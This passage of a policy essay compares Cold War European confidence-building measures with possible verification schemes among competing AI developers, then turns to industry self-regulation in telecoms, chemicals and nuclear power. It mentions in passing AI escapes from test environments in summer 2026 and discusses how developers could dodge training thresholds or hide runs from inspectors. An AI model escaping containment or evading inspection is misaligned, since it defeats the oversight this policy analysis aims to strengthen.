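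Gorbachev's leadership explains the Soviet Union's agreement to the Stockholm measures better than it explains their content. By Darilek's count, the measures took more than six years to negotiate, including preparations. When Gorbachev wanted to reassure the West in 1986, the forum was already in session, with a list of measures and delegations that had argued over the thresholds. Without this groundwork, he might have needed years to produce the same text, and by 1990 upheaval at home was distracting the Soviet government. It seems likely that the talks determined how quickly and precisely the two sides could use a political opening but did little to create it.

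Darilek largely agrees. He thinks that political improvements made the negotiations possible and that the agreements had little to do with the revolutions that ended the Cold War. Lundin urges "extreme caution" about cause and effect, and points out that an agreement on inspections can result from better relations as well as contribute to them. Desjardins raised the same objection. The evidence mostly supports her on the main Soviet concession, but less so on the talks' survival, since the decision to hold the Stockholm conference came when relations were close to their worst.

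### Whether the measures changed what governments believed

The new rules worked in the sense that states followed them. After the measures had been in force for more than a year, Rittberger and colleagues found "no lack of compliance", relying on American and West German government reports. From 1987, Soviet and East German officers came to watch large exercises in West Germany. Lundin, who observed several of these exercises, writes that some of the officers had never been to a Western country or met Western soldiers. They saw NATO's tanks and ordinary villages with BMWs and Mercedes parked outside the houses. Western commanders worried about what the visitors might learn.

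These visits don't clearly favor either the process view or the published-standard view, because compulsory observation was a term in a public text and also put officers from opposing armies in the same field. The talks had mostly involved diplomats. Soldiers had the most reason to stay away, and bringing them in required a binding rule.

In *Toward an East—West Security Regime*, Rittberger, Efinger and Mendler (1990) called the measures an evolving "security regime", meaning a set of explicit rules that states agree on to govern their conduct in one area, and that lead each state to expect certain behavior from the others. A security regime doesn't need to end a rivalry. The two alliances still disagreed about almost everything, but they shared an interest in avoiding an accidental war and differed mostly on how to do so. Rittberger and colleagues credit the measures with reducing the likelihood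 of a surprise attack, making it harder for an alliance to intervene in one of its own members, and making crises more stable. They also say the regime had already affected how governments perceived military threats.

Their 1988 study offers fairly weak evidence for that last claim. It relies heavily on public statements by leaders such as Ronald Reagan, Gorbachev and the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who had just signed the agreement and had good reason to praise it. Nobody seems to have measured what defence officials believed before and after the first inspections. Rittberger and colleagues also report that some analysts thought the measures would barely affect the Warsaw Pact's military options, and that one feared they would create false confidence.

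In the spring of 1986, before the Stockholm text was final, the RAND Corporation attempted a direct test of confidence- and security-building measures. It ran two games simulating a crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union to see whether the measures would help the players make important distinctions, make no difference or do harm. *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis* (Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues, 1987) reported no evidence that the measures either reduced or increased the risk of misjudgement. The players tended to concentrate on their own beliefs and ignore evidence about the other side's intentions.

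Two games can't settle much, but this result is a problem for every calculation that assumes people revise their beliefs when they see new evidence. If decision-makers in a crisis ignore new evidence such as inspection reports, CSBMs probably do most of their good before the crisis begins. Years of announced exercises teach an army what its neighbour's normal activity looks like, which makes unusual activity easier to notice. Genscher made this argument for the Stockholm measures in 1986. The RAND games couldn't have detected this effect because they simulated only the crisis.

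The Soviet Union's unilateral military cuts, which the Stockholm agreement didn't require, seem to have reassured NATO most. Scherbak describes a Soviet plan to cut 500,000 personnel, 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 820 warplanes. The Soviet Union was also removing bridge-building units, which an army needs mainly to advance, from its allies' territory. He cites an estimate by the London-based Institute of Strategic Studies that unilateral cuts, once complete, would virtually remove the threat of a surprise attack. American defence officials thought their warning time had grown to three months.

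By Kydd's reasoning, these cuts were a much stronger signal than accepting three inspections a year, because a government planning an invasion would be unlikely to give up the equipment for it. The cuts also addressed the problem shown on Ogarkov's map, which no amount of advance notice could have solved. Scherbak says that the Stockholm measures could not effectively have prevented an armed conflict without deep cuts in forces. He was defending his government's policy, but the Western reactions he cites support his view.

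The cuts and the improvement in relations made further measures easier to agree and less necessary. The 1990 Vienna Document added detailed exchanges of data on forces, a computer network for sending notifications, visits to air bases and a Conflict Prevention Centre. In the parallel talks on conventional forces, NATO dropped its proposals to restrict exercises and keep equipment in monitored storage because negotiators ran out of time and the receding Soviet threat left less reason to press for them. Governments found it easier to reduce their armies than to accept limits on how they could use them, and the resulting Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, mainly limited how many weapons each side could have and where.

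Statistical work is more favorable to CSBMs, at least as a way to make other agreements last. *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013) uses 43 arms-control negotiations and agreements to compare narrow deals, which governments can reach quickly, with broad ones. Nelson's findings suggest that agreements last longer when they combine a wide range of terms, including CSBMs, to deal with several kinds of uncertainty over time. She attributes the CFE treaty's durability to its intrusive CSBMs.

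The finding fits the published-standard view, but 43 cases aren't many, and governments already on good terms may both accept more inspections and keep their agreements longer. An agreement can also last without trust. When Nelson's study appeared, the CFE treaty was still legally in force, but Russia had stopped taking part in it six years earlier.

### The decline after 2007

Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, so for 16 years the treaty continued to exist while one of its most important members ignored it. The Vienna Document also survived, as did the organisation behind it. That organisation, the CSCE, had become the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995, with permanent institutions that the negotiators of 1975 never had. But governments let the measures go out of date, first because NATO countries were unwilling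 to revise them and later because Russia was. By the mid-2010s, security analysts were complaining that states neither took the measures seriously nor used them.

In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain why its forces were massed near Ukraine's borders. Since 1990, the document had obliged states to consult each other about "unusual and unscheduled" military activities such as this buildup. Russia didn't explain, and on 24 February it invaded.

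The measures set no threshold for "unusual" activities, so a state could claim that its own were normal. But a sharper definition probably would not have stopped the invasion, since publicly available satellite photographs had already shown the troops. The measures were designed to keep governments from going to war by mistake, and they included no penalty that could deter a government that had decided to go to war.

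This history counts against a strong version of the process view. By 2022, officials had been meeting, exchanging data and visiting each other's bases for more than three decades, and Russia's leaders still chose war. A supporter could answer that the process had ended long before, because governments had mostly stopped working out new measures with their rivals, and filling in an annual form isn't the same thing. That may be true, but they probably stopped partly because relations had worsened, so the lapse in negotiation may be a result of lost trust rather than its cause. The record fits better with Macintosh's more modest claim that the process amplifies a potential for better relations, since little of that potential was left by 2022.

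The decline also shows that a published text can remain in force after the trust it was supposed to create has gone. Verification depended on the inspected state's consent, which Russia could withdraw without renouncing the document. Supporters of published standards can fairly say that they never expected a text to work without checks, and that the checks on Russia under the CFE treaty ended in 2007. The Vienna Document was still useful in one way in 2022. It gave Russia a clear duty to consult, which made its failure to explain itself harder to excuse as ordinary secrecy, although by then other governments learned little from Russia's silence that they couldn't already see.

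The years after 2007 fit the sceptical view best, because compliance depended on what the Russian government wanted. They give little support to the more alarming claim that such measures give their members false confidence. Many people in Europe doubted until the last days that Russia would attack, but its conduct under the Vienna Document could hardly have reassured them.

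## How far the European experience applies to competing AI developers

In 1986, the European measures got hostile armies to accept inspectors they had no right to turn away, though the measures did not prevent a war in 2022. AI developers have not given each other any comparable right of inspection. Whether they could do so depends partly on what made the measures possible in Europe.

### Fisher's preconditions

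In *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998), Fisher sorts the conditions behind the European agreements into three groups: the setting, the conduct of the negotiations, and political events. She argues that the first two may have been necessary, but that it took political events to start the process and push it towards more demanding measures.

Cold War Europe had two roughly equal blocs, each dominated by a superpower, which may have made agreements easier to reach. AI developers don't form blocs, and no developer can make commitments on behalf of the others. The European states also shared centuries of history, culture and religion. The developers, or at least the American ones, compare better on this point, because their researchers read the same papers and have often worked for rival companies.

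Fisher's list of European conditions also includes governments strong enough to make agreements that their successors would keep, and civilian control of most armies. AI companies partly meet the first condition, since a chief executive can sign a contract that stays in force after she leaves. The closest equivalent to civilian control would be a safety commitment that binds the people who schedule launches, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has one.

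In Europe, officials already met through many institutions, including NATO, the Warsaw Pact, the European Community and the CSCE. AI developers have only the Frontier Model Forum, government testing institutes and a planned standards authority. Public pressure also helped in Europe, where large peace movements, especially in West Germany, pushed leaders to keep talking after the nuclear negotiations collapsed in late 1983. AI developers face opposing pressures, from politicians who want binding safety rules and from subscribers who have sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

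Finally, any fight in Europe might have become a nuclear war, so each side had a strong reason to cooperate a little with its enemy. Some AI executives also say their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely that is, and a company that doubts the danger has less reason to accept an inspector.

Fisher names three features of the negotiations themselves. First, the military measures were part of a wider package, so states could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. At the outset, according to Krepon in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, the East wanted economic gains and the West wanted better treatment of human rights. Developers have less to trade, because a company that offered a rival a commercial concession in return for an inspection would risk an antitrust case. Second, the European talks were dull. Public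 attention was on the nuclear negotiations, which left the diplomats working on troop exercises freer to compromise. AI safety standards now make headlines, although engineers can probably still argue about test formats without attracting public attention. Third, progress was gradual and took almost thirty years, and developers are unlikely to have that long.

The political events are the hardest to match. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed both superpowers how close they could come to destroying each other, and the Washington–Moscow hotline followed. The escapes from test environments in summer 2026 may have been a mild version of this for developers. But before the Helsinki agreement, governments had also settled much of their main dispute by accepting Europe's postwar borders and reaching a deal on Berlin. Developers' main dispute is over customers, and they could only settle it in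 the same way by dividing the market among themselves, which competition law forbids. They therefore have to build confidence while that dispute continues.

This needn't rule out every measure. Fisher notes that India and Pakistan, and several Middle Eastern states, agreed on modest measures without recognising each other's territorial claims. Krepon calls such first steps "conflict avoidance". They require little political will, since no prudent leader wants an accidental war. The next step, real confidence building, is much harder, and he thought South Asia and the Middle East were stuck before it. Pakistan had put off military band exchanges and joint mountaineering expeditions with India, which its officials had come to see as cosmetic. Leaders in both countries still valued the measures against accidental war. If developers follow the same pattern, they will warn each other about dangerous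 faults long before they accept inspections, and when relations worsen they will first drop friendly contact for its own sake.

Fisher also borrows the idea that a conflict has to be "ripe" for agreement. In Richard Haass's version, both sides must prefer an agreement to none, their leaders must be able to make one, the terms must be acceptable at home, and both must accept the way of negotiating. Developers arguably meet the first condition, but the antitrust dispute suggests they don't yet meet the last. Ripeness is easy to recognize after a deal but hard to recognize beforehand. Fisher warns against drawing general rules from one historical case and, like Lundin, is wary of crediting the measures with the change in East–West relations.

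### Armies and AI companies compared

The European measures addressed the fear of a surprise attack, and good evidence that a military exercise was only an exercise removed most of that fear. An AI developer fears instead that a rival will skip safeguards and take its customers, or cause an accident that brings strict regulation on every developer. It learns little about either risk from knowing that the rival has a training run under way. Developers also have less reason than states did to look hard for warning signs, because a state that missed the signs of an invasion would itself be invaded, whereas much of the harm from a careless developer may fall on the public.

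Inspectors would also have less to look at. An army preparing to invade must move people, fuel and vehicles along roads, where satellites and villagers can see them. A satellite photograph of a data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are even harder to monitor. A copy fits on a few storage drives, so inspectors can't count copies the way they count tanks in a depot. Developers can also change safeguards such as filters and approval rules in an afternoon.

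Talks at the pace that suited armies would be too slow for AI. The Stockholm conference lasted 32 months, and in that time newer models would have overtaken the ones that were most advanced when talks began. Developers could agree early on things that change slowly, such as whom to call after an incident, and revise the rest of the agreement often.

Thirty-five states took part in the CSCE, but because of the alliances, each government worried mainly about one opponent. A developer may have to worry about several rivals at once, and would then need more trust in each. If it has one rival that is 90% likely to keep its safeguards, that is well above the 2/3 required in the original assurance game. If it has four such rivals and they decide independently, the chance that all four keep their safeguards is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just too low if any one of them could take its customers by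 cutting corners.

A company can also leave more easily than a state can. The Soviet Union could break an agreement, but it would still border Poland. A developer can leave a standards body, be sold, or stop competing, and a newcomer that never signed anything can take its place.

AI researchers often move between competing companies, whereas Soviet officers did not take jobs at NATO headquarters. Jack Clark, for example, co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 post on cooperation and later co-founded Anthropic. Such moves give each company people who know how a rival behaved under pressure. Their knowledge is better evidence than a visitor gets from a prepared tour, though it goes out of date. The moves also make companies more protective of trade secrets, and a researcher whom both sides trusted may be working somewhere else by the next meeting.

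Europe's neutral states could keep the talks going because a war would have hurt them too and because the consensus rule gave them a vote. It isn't obvious who could do this for AI. University researchers have the expertise but no vote. Government testing institutes have some influence, but a company may see them as serving a particular state. An industry forum depends on its members for money. Large customers and insurers might come closest, since an accident would hurt them and developers need their business. The go-between may not have to be neutral. Krepon describes how American aircraft checked, with the consent of both sides, that Israel and Syria kept to their 1974 disengagement agreement, although the United States had its own interests in the Middle East.

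Finally, governments can penalize AI developers for breaking an agreement. A court can enforce a contract between two AI companies, and a regulator can order both to admit inspectors. No court could fine the Soviet Union for hiding an exercise, and the Vienna Document had no penalties when Russia ignored it. An American and a Chinese developer have no common government, though, so the European comparison fits them better than it fits two companies in San Francisco.

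### Proposals for AI measures

Most work applying confidence-building measures to AI has focused on countries, even when companies took part. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop on AI's risks to international security, held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, helped write the report, though OpenAI's page for it says that the report's claims don't represent any employer's views.

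The participants identified these measures:

- hotlines for crises;
- sharing information about incidents;
- public documents, often called "system cards", that describe a model's uses, limits and test results;
- watermarks and other ways to show where content came from;
- joint "red teaming", meaning attempts to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults;
- table-top exercises, in which people act out their response to an imagined crisis;
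- sharing datasets and evaluations.

The measures were meant to stop AI from causing misunderstandings, escalation or the spread of weapons between states. For example, a fake video might start a crisis, or a commander might not know whether a person or a machine had ordered an attack. Shoker and colleagues include developers because they make the models and can carry out many of the measures. They say sharing datasets can help build trust among AI companies in different countries, but they don't examine whether rivals would come to believe in each other's restraint.

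They like voluntary measures because these are easier to negotiate than treaties, attract parties that wouldn't risk their credibility on a formal commitment, and can "start small" and grow into formal rules. They also note that such measures are easy to modify and discard. That is convenient, but it makes the measures less useful for building trust, because an easy pledge is weak evidence that a party can be trusted. The Helsinki measures also started small, and reaching compulsory inspections took eleven years and a new Soviet leader.

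Shoker and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary during the spy balloon crisis of February 2023. Participants couldn't agree on what counts as an "incident" or why anyone would report one. Outsiders often can't check a system card because it may describe a version of the model that they can't use. An adversary might also overstate or understate what its model can do. An incident database would also need funding and staff.

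Shoker and colleagues observe that improving a model's performance and making it safer are partly separate lines of research, so companies can release safety tests without giving away what makes their products good. This explains a lot about what rivals share, but it also means that such sharing takes little trust. The workshop was itself a small case of competitors working out measures together. It would have been useful to ask participants before and after how far they trusted the other companies, but Shoker and colleagues don't report doing so.

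The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) put similar ideas to governments. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reports on a workshop in May 2024 with delegates from every UN regional group. They scored possible measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the averages:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
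|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on areas of unacceptable risk and how to handle them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found publishing a strategy easiest to accept, but thought that agreeing on which risks are unacceptable would achieve more. The differences are small and Puscas calls the results illustrative, so they are weak evidence. Still, the low score for a new expert group casts some doubt on starting with a standing forum. Some delegates feared duplicating existing talks, and small delegations were short of staff.

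Her review of other fields is more informative about companies. In outer space, government talks stalled, and commercial operators began writing their own best practices to protect their investments. So competitors can set standards together without a government leading them, though self-interest is enough to explain this case. Under the treaty that bans biological weapons, states are supposed to report on their laboratories and outbreaks every year, but many send the forms irregularly or not at all. Mistakes in the forms can also damage trust, because a report that contradicts public information looks like deceit, even though the cause may be two ministries that didn't talk to each other. An AI developer that rushed out a safety report could lose trust in the same way.

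### The OSCE's cyber measures

Cyber security is an intermediate case between troops and AI. The parties are governments, as they were at Helsinki, but the capability is software, and private companies own much of the equipment. According to *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security*, published by the OSCE, OSCE members adopted 11 transparency measures in 2013 and five cooperative ones in 2016. None is legally binding, but all 57 states made a political commitment to follow them.

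The measures mostly involve communication. States share information on their policies and on software weaknesses, and each names an emergency contact for the others. In 2013 they also agreed to exchange lists of their national terms, hoping to produce a common glossary, because they used the same words to mean different things. Rival AI developers also differ in what they mean by "incident" and "safeguard".

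States do use the contact network. The OSCE first tested it in 2016, by checking whether contacts responded, and counted 86 contacts from 51 states at the fourth annual meeting. Cybil Portal's *Strengthening the Work of the CBM 8 PoC Crisis Communication Network* describes a project that also planned visits between states that disagree, modelled on the OSCE's older military measures. But attending a meeting in Vienna is easy, and attendance figures can't show whether anyone became less afraid of a cyberattack. interface's *Cyber Confidence Building Measures* finds little research on how states carry out measures like these.

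Many of the 57 states had accepted inspections of their armies, but their cyber measures include no equivalent and provide only for contacts and sharing information. In Puscas's survey of measures for troops, space, cyber security and biology, the only examples that limit what a state may do come from the Vienna Document's rules on exercises. AI developers may well also stop at contacts and sharing information unless somebody makes them go further.

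### Stockholm's rules in AI terms

Rewriting the Stockholm rules for AI developers can show how far the comparison applies. The version below is only an illustration, and no developer has proposed it.

| Stockholm rule | AI version | What it would reveal | Secret at risk | Could anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days' notice of large exercises | 42 days' notice of training runs above a set amount of computing power | That a new model is coming, and roughly how large | Timing and budget of the next product | Partly: the developer's records can confirm a declared run, but a hidden run is hard to find |
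| Yearly calendar | List of large runs planned for the next year | The rival's pace and ambitions | Its product plans | Only afterwards, by comparing the list with later notices |
| Invited observers | Observers at tests for dangerous abilities before a release | How carefully the rival tests, and how it reacts to a bad result | Test methods and the new model's abilities | Mostly: people can watch a test, but need technical access to confirm that the tested model is the one released |
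| Up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal | Up to three visits at short notice to check safeguards | Whether safeguards are in place on an ordinary day | Security arrangements and training methods | Partly: inspectors can check settings, logs and staff accounts, but not rule out hidden models or copied weights |

Giving notice of training runs could make things worse, even though it seems the natural first step. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) required notices of military exercises to include the purpose, the dates, the commanding level, the numbers of troops and tanks, and the area with map coordinates. A neighbour needed those facts to tell an exercise from an attack. From the AI equivalents, a rival would learn how fast a developer is moving but not how careful it is. If the rival learns that it is about to lose its lead, it has more to gain from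 skipping its own safeguards, and an assurance game may turn into a prisoner's dilemma.

Puscas cites a UN expert group on space that distinguishes measures dealing with capabilities from measures dealing with behaviour. AI developers need measures that deal with behaviour. A more useful notice would leave out the size of the training run and state which tests the developer will perform, what results would delay the release, and who can order the delay. Rivals could later see whether the developer had done what it said.

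Developers could also get round a threshold. Under the Stockholm rules, troops and tanks counted together only if they took part in a single activity under a single command, so a state had some room to split an exercise in two. A developer could train a model in stages, each below the limit, or improve an existing model with much less computing power. Shoker and colleagues say that better algorithms and cheap fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, leave controls on hardware insufficient to prevent misuse. Developers would also need an exemption like the one for alerts, so that they could urgently retrain a model to fix a dangerous fault, but they could easily abuse it.

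The calendar of military exercises would suit AI least. The CSCE allowed states to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops in 1987 only if they appeared in the calendar exchanged by 15 December 1986. Generals can plan that far ahead, but a developer's plans for next November may depend on a result it gets in March. Even an honest calendar would soon be wrong, and rivals couldn't tell a change of plan from a lie. It would also give competitors the kind of information that antitrust lawyers most want them not to share. A regulator could keep the calendar confidential, but then it would do little to build trust between developers.

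Observers look more promising. The Stockholm agreement let each state send two observers, so with five developers, eight rival employees could watch each test. The host had to brief observers on the exercise and give them a map so that they could confirm it was "non-threatening in character". A developer could tell observers which abilities it was testing for and let them propose extra tasks. However, the CSCE rules didn't require hosts to open restricted sites. This exception did limited damage in Europe because exercises took place in open country, where observers could learn a lot without entering a missile base. An AI test takes place entirely inside the restricted site, so keeping the exception might leave observers with nothing to watch. If developers dropped it, they would probably insist on outside experts instead of rivals. A rival would then have to trust the experts' account instead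 of watching its competitor at work.

When a developer makes many changes to its models, a few random inspections a year could expose a habit of skipping required tests but would probably miss a single lapse before an important launch, which may be the one that matters. If a developer makes 20 important changes in a year and skips the tests on one of them, three inspections of changes picked at random will catch it 15% of the time. If it skips the tests on five, at least one inspection will find a breach 60% of the time. With the penalty of 3 from the earlier example, a developer facing a 15% chance of detection is still better off dropping its safeguards, however much it trusts its rival. At 60%, it should keep them if it is at least 20% sure that its rival will too. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any breach they see and receive no tip-offs, though former employees might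 well provide some.

Sharing the quota would also be difficult, because three inspections among four rivals would leave one without any. NATO countries could rely on an ally's inspection of the Soviet army, but AI developers have no allies of that kind, so they would need a single inspectorate that they all trusted. Brundage and colleagues thought that even a moderately thorough audit could miss a secret training run, so the inspectorate would have to be unusually good.

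### Where the comparison is useful

The European record is most useful to developers as a guide to preparation, because earlier groundwork let diplomats act quickly when Gorbachev created an opening. Developers can likewise agree on terms, contacts and test records before anyone is ready to accept an inspector. A serious accident might create the political opening, and developers would do better to define "incident" before then. The cyber measures suggest that rivals can make such preparations even when relations are poor. Krepon adds that ambitious first steps tend to fail without a record of smaller ones, as they did between North and South Korea.

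The comparison breaks down because a developer's safeguards are harder to observe than military preparations. The Stockholm measures covered things that an attacker needed and an officer could see from a hillside. A developer can abandon its safeguards without moving anything, and the evidence lies in records it has good commercial reasons to hide. Copying the European list would therefore produce a lot of information about which developers are ahead but little about how careful they are. Fisher advises against transplanting European tools in any case, and would start from the causes of the particular conflict.

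This suggests that AI developers should start by inviting observers to safety tests, before they adopt notices or calendars. Observers would see how a company behaves under mild pressure, they could start work with existing methods, and one company could invite them without waiting for the rest. Steinberg (2003), in *Confidence Building and the Concept of Spillover in Mediterranean Conflicts*, warns that contact limited to a small elite may leave wider hostility untouched. The observers should therefore meet both the safety team and the managers who will decide whether a bad result delays the launch.

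## What happened when competitors in other industries set standards together

Phone companies, chemical manufacturers, nuclear power operators and stockbrokers all wrote rules with their competitors before AI developers did, and researchers have measured what followed in some of these industries. Most of these businesses competed for customers, unlike the armies of Cold War Europe.

### Engineers on the same committees

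A mobile phone has to work with other companies' network equipment, so competing firms send engineers to committees that write common technical specifications. In a 2001 study of 87 mobile network operators and equipment makers, Lori Rosenkopf, Anca Metiu and Varghese George found that firms that had sat on the same committees were more likely to later form alliances, meaning formal agreements to work together. The effect was weaker for firms that already had many alliances, which makes sense if committees mainly help companies get to know possible partners.

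Knowledge at Wharton's *Informal Knowledge Networks Can Lead to More Formal Strategic Alliances* describes this as a "bottom-up" process. People well below the top of each company develop ideas together, and those ideas reach the executives who make the alliances. These alliances may also be more likely to succeed, because the people who understand the technology supported them from the start. The result is encouraging for the process view, because friendships between engineers in the phone industry apparently did affect what their companies did.

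An alliance is a poor measure of trust in the sense used here, though. A company that forms one risks its partner copying its methods or doing bad work, but it also has a contract, expects to make money, and can choose a partner that sells something different. A network operator that signs a deal with a handset maker, for example, isn't relying on a rival to hold back. Two AI developers could build a product together while each suspected the other of skimping on safety tests.

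Firms may also have picked their committees with future partners in mind. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, studied wireless phone standards, where small committees develop each new specification. They found that firms join partly to improve their position in the network of companies that work together. A firm that already hopes for an alliance with Nokia might first send an engineer to a committee where Nokia is active. Joining the committee would then come before the alliance without causing it, so the order of events isn't enough to show that committee work leads to alliances.

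However, the firms tended to join projects when they had fewer ties to the proposing company through other industry groups, and when their technology differed from that company's. This fits a search for useful new partners better than a habit of working with familiar ones. A standards organisation could test whether serving on committees together leads to alliances by filling places on its most popular committees by lottery and checking whether the winners formed more alliances than the losers.

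Companies also compete within standards committees. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed firms over several years in the Third Generation Partnership Project, which writes international specifications for mobile networks. Leiponen found that firms that took part in technical groups outside the project contributed significantly more to its new specifications. Firms that had become central to the committees could influence the outcome further by requesting changes to specifications already under way. A company may therefore send good engineers to every meeting because it wants the standard to suit its own products.

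There is better evidence that members learn from each other. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) used the membership lists of 32 wireless industry groups from 2000 to 2005. Firms that belonged to the same informal technical groups were significantly more likely to cite each other's inventions in later patents essential to a third-generation phone standard, so they evidently knew more about each other's work and built on it. This supports the idea that joint work gives rivals shared technical knowledge, but a firm can cite a competitor's patent without having any view of the competitor's character.

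A company that departed from a phone standard mostly hurt itself, as with USB. The committees are therefore not evidence of whether working together restrains companies that could profit by cheating, as chemical companies could.

### A chemical code without inspectors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little about its reputation alone. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations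 have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

Responsible Care had much of what the process view recommends. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which members could discuss problems and negotiate solutions. The programme's public text set out ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it was vague on the most important points. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade, partly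 because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without sanctions. They used the toxic emissions reports that US plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms belonged to Responsible Care and owned about a third of the plants.

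To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and the kind of product it made. A plant's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a firm's score was an average across its plants.

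Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparisons they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about saying that the code did harm, but more confident that it didn't speed up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over this period. It improved faster after 1990 than before, but non-members accounted for the acceleration, possibly because the code drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to the firms that hadn't joined.

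Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. Such a pattern can make joining hurt a firm's reputation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of the dirtier half of an industry and 8% of the cleaner half join a code. A rival that knew nothing else about a firm should then lower its estimate of the chance that the firm is in the cleaner half from 50% to 40% when the firm joins. By contrast, the pledge in the opening section counted slightly in a signatory's favour.

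Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three general problems with industry self-regulation. Firms that perform badly may join to hide their poor performance, which economists call adverse selection. Members may stop trying once they have joined, which is moral hazard. Other firms may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The first two problems make signing a code weaker evidence of how a firm performs, because the code can hide differences between members.

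The results have other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier in 1990 than they were. If so, they may have improved slowly because they had already made the easy improvements. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms, and the code covered more than emissions.

A later study covering more years, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results for the code. It examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods meant to account for firms choosing whether to join. Members' plants produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of reductions.

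By contrast, estimates for the same years suggest that membership reduced accidents by between 0.66 and 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Companies may have made better use of each other's advice on accidents because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, joint work should improve safeguards that protect the developer itself, such as defences against theft, more than those that protect only other people.

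### Adding outside certification

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an official defending the programme responded to the criticism by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party checks. From 2005, members also had to get outside certification. On the published-standard view, this should have helped, because it added the check that King and Lenox had found missing.

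*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, on average. The study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared program members with non-members before and after certification began. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado had reported that certification lowered emissions, but that preliminary result does not appear in the published paper.

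Certification also did not clearly reduce accidents. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants owned by 566 member and non-member firms over the same 15 years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The study may have missed a small effect, and members may already have been preventing the accidents that certification would have prevented. Still, both results are disappointing for anyone who expects audits to change how companies behave.

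The most likely reason is that the certifiers checked companies' management systems, not how demanding their targets were. A company can have an excellent management system, with targets, training records and a responsible executive, even if the targets are easy to meet. Process standards for AI have the same weakness. In addition, a company that failed to get its certificate risked losing only its membership.

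The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports continued progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) states that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and sulphur oxide emissions, relative to output, by 39%. Nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits. These improvements may be real, but the figures don't compare members with non-members. Members were also improving in the 1990s, and only a comparison showed that other firms were improving at least as fast.

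### Nuclear operators as hostages

The US nuclear industry faced a similar crisis in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Claims Journal, 2010). The government already had a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was considering stricter rules. In the same period, the companies took the initiative on training their operators, according to a National Academies report.

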